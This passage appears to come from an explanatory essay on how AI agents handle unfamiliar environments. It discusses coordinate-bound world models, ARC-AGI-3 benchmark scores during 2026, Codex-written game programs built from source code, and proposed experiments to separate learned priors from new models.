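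The new rooms differed in both layout and location, so Mesbah and Wu also tested each change separately. In one test, they moved the training room 26 or 39 cells sideways and left everything inside it unchanged. Stepping forward still moved the agent one cell unless something blocked it, but the agents that relied on coordinates made larger errors. The supposedly generic model they had learned was tied to particular coordinates instead of holding anywhere.

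When the room stayed in place and the obstacles moved, the model was too generic. Coordinates contain no information about new obstacles, so a frozen model that receives only coordinates can't predict where they will block the agent. Distance observations give the agent the information it needs about the current layout.

The experiment is a hard test of reuse because each agent was trained in only one room. Training in hundreds of locations would much more strongly favor learning that coordinates don't matter. TD-MPC learns its own internal representation, which could have discarded the irrelevant coordinates but often didn't.

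### Games without instructions

In the hardest tests of unfamiliar environments, agents have to discover the rules for themselves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It has 135 turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. People with no prior knowledge of the games solved all of them, while every leading AI model tested at the time scored below 1%.

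To score a level, the number of actions a good human player needed is divided by the number the AI needed, and the result is squared, with a maximum of 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25%. This scoring tests how quickly an agent works out its situation, although the score also falls if the agent understands the game but plans badly.

Scores rose quickly during 2026:

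| Reported | System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, with earlier reasoning kept | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard, with the model's own notes kept | 62.7% |
| December | Tufa Labs | Competition winner | 72.56% |
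| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Special setup for the provider | 100% |

The September result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the two December results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Because the setups differ, the table is a better guide to the overall trend than to the ranking of particular systems. An agent that solved every level but took about 26% more actions than the human player on each would score 62.7%.

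What an agent remembers about the current game greatly affects how well it plays. In the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that kept this reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. The new score is nearly five times as high, so OpenAI's "tripled" probably refers to another baseline.

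Both setups used the same model weights, and so any prior they contained, which means the improvement came from retaining information about the game in progress. This is good evidence that a prior without such a memory is not enough for these games. It is weaker evidence that agents need an explicit model, because the retained reasoning could have included rules, plans or just a list of failed moves.

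Some agents write rules down. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebra and formulated equations for reflections, which the researchers hadn't seen a model do before. It also set a new record, but the equations may not have been the reason, because it differed from earlier models in many other ways. A direct test would run one model with the same memory in two conditions, only one of which would require it to state the rules and check their predictions before acting. None of these results includes that comparison.

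### Reading the rules

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer, because it varied whether the same language model had a written description of the environment. The researchers gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various games and control problems. Codex wrote a program to play, which it could revise after trying it out. The finished program played without further help from the language model and received only the observations an ordinary player would get.

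These programs beat standard model-free agents on 15 of 16 tasks, usually with far less experience. Codex needed 1,789 steps of play to reach an 80% success rate in a game about finding a key and opening a door, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000.

The source code made less difference than this suggests. When Codex had only a description of the task and its interface, its programs scored lower than those written from the source code on eight of the 16 tasks, higher on three and the same on five. In one game with four rooms, both sets of programs always reached the goal. Those written from the source code used the fact that every inner wall has exactly one opening to infer unseen parts of the map. They took 28.4 actions on average, compared with 34.4 for the others.

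The code mattered much more when Codex couldn't try things out. In a simulated kitchen, it had to write a program for four tasks using only recordings. When the recordings contained few complete successes, the programs finished all four tasks in 92% of attempts with the source code and 3% without it. With better recordings, the figures were 63% and 41%, although they varied widely between programs. An explicit model is most useful when the agent has little chance to learn from its own actions. However, Codex could still have worked out a model from its experience without the code, so these results compare having a correct model at the start with having to find one.

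Zhang and colleagues also tested finished programs on changed versions of their games. Codex then revised each program once after reading the new version's code, without playing it:

| Game | Original program | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, 8 × 8 grid (original) | 100% | not needed |
| Moving obstacles, 16 × 16 grid | 84% | 100% |
| Moving obstacles, 6 × 6 grid, randomised | 15% | 100% |
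| Moving obstacles, 5 × 5 grid, randomised | 19% | 100% |
| StarCraft battle, 8 against 9 (original) | 85% | not needed |
| StarCraft battle, 10 against 11 | could not run | 94% |
| StarCraft battle, 5 against 6 | could not run | 14% |
| StarCraft battle, 27 against 30 | could not run | 0% |

The original programs had rules suited to one configuration, and in the small grids they lost most of their success when the configuration changed. Consulting a model of the new game restored that success. The two StarCraft failures show that an accurate model is not enough, because the agent still has to use it to choose good tactics.

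An agent that reads the source code also avoids the hardest part of an unfamiliar environment, which is working out its rules. Zhang and colleagues note that a model may not match the real dynamics, and propose studying incomplete and uncertain models next.

### When almost everything is a familiar combination

A defender of learned priors can reply that rules absent from training become rare as training broadens. A language model has read about gravity, mirrors, keys, switches and thousands of games. Reversing gravity on contact might be new to an agent that has only played platform games, but a language model can assemble the rule from "gravity", "reverse" and "on contact". The regression experiments support this reply, because once the training tasks were diverse enough, the networks handled a whole space of tasks after seeing a tiny part of it. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from under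 1% to 100% in nine months also supports it.

The reply that a new environment only recombines familiar elements is true by definition if the elements can be as basic as computer instructions, since any computable rule is a combination of those. AIXI's prior already includes every computable environment. The important difference is how much information the agent needs to identify the right combination. Suppose a game's rules are built from 50 equally likely elements. A rule made of three elements in order is one of 125,000 and takes about 17 bits to identify, while a rule made of ten takes about 56. Each yes-or-no experiment provides at most one bit, so the agent needs at least as many experiments as bits. If the agent has learned the ten-element rule in training as one of 1,000 equally likely units, ten experiments could be enough.

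Broader training therefore makes the environment easier to identify, but even an agent that knows every element in advance still has to find out which ones are present in this game and how they fit together. The reply is a good argument for rich priors but gives little support for policies that rely on the prior alone. It also doesn't show whether current agents can handle combinations beyond those that their training made easy.

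The evidence on that point is mixed. In an early test on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with software that people had built for it, and zero on an unfamiliar one. Later models needed no such help, but The Decoder points out that Opus 5 appeared after the benchmark's format had become public, so its developers could have trained it on similar puzzles. Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, provides a partial check. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on that genre of game. An agent that relies on familiar combinations would be expected to produce the same result, though this is only one comparison between two models.

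A better test would control the training data. Researchers could leave one mechanic out of training completely, then test agents on two games that people find equally hard, one that depends on the missing mechanic and one that recombines mechanics from training. An agent limited to familiar combinations should keep failing at the first game however long it explores. An agent that can build a new model should eventually succeed, but need more evidence than in the second game. This test is practical for small networks, but hard for large language models because their training data may describe the missing mechanic.

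Even if the agent succeeded, it might have found a routine that happened to work without understanding the rule. To find out, researchers could ask it to predict the results of actions it had never tried, including actions that wouldn't help it win. They could also make one rule in its notes false. If the agent uses the notes as its model, it should act on the false rule at first, notice that its predictions fail, and correct the rule.
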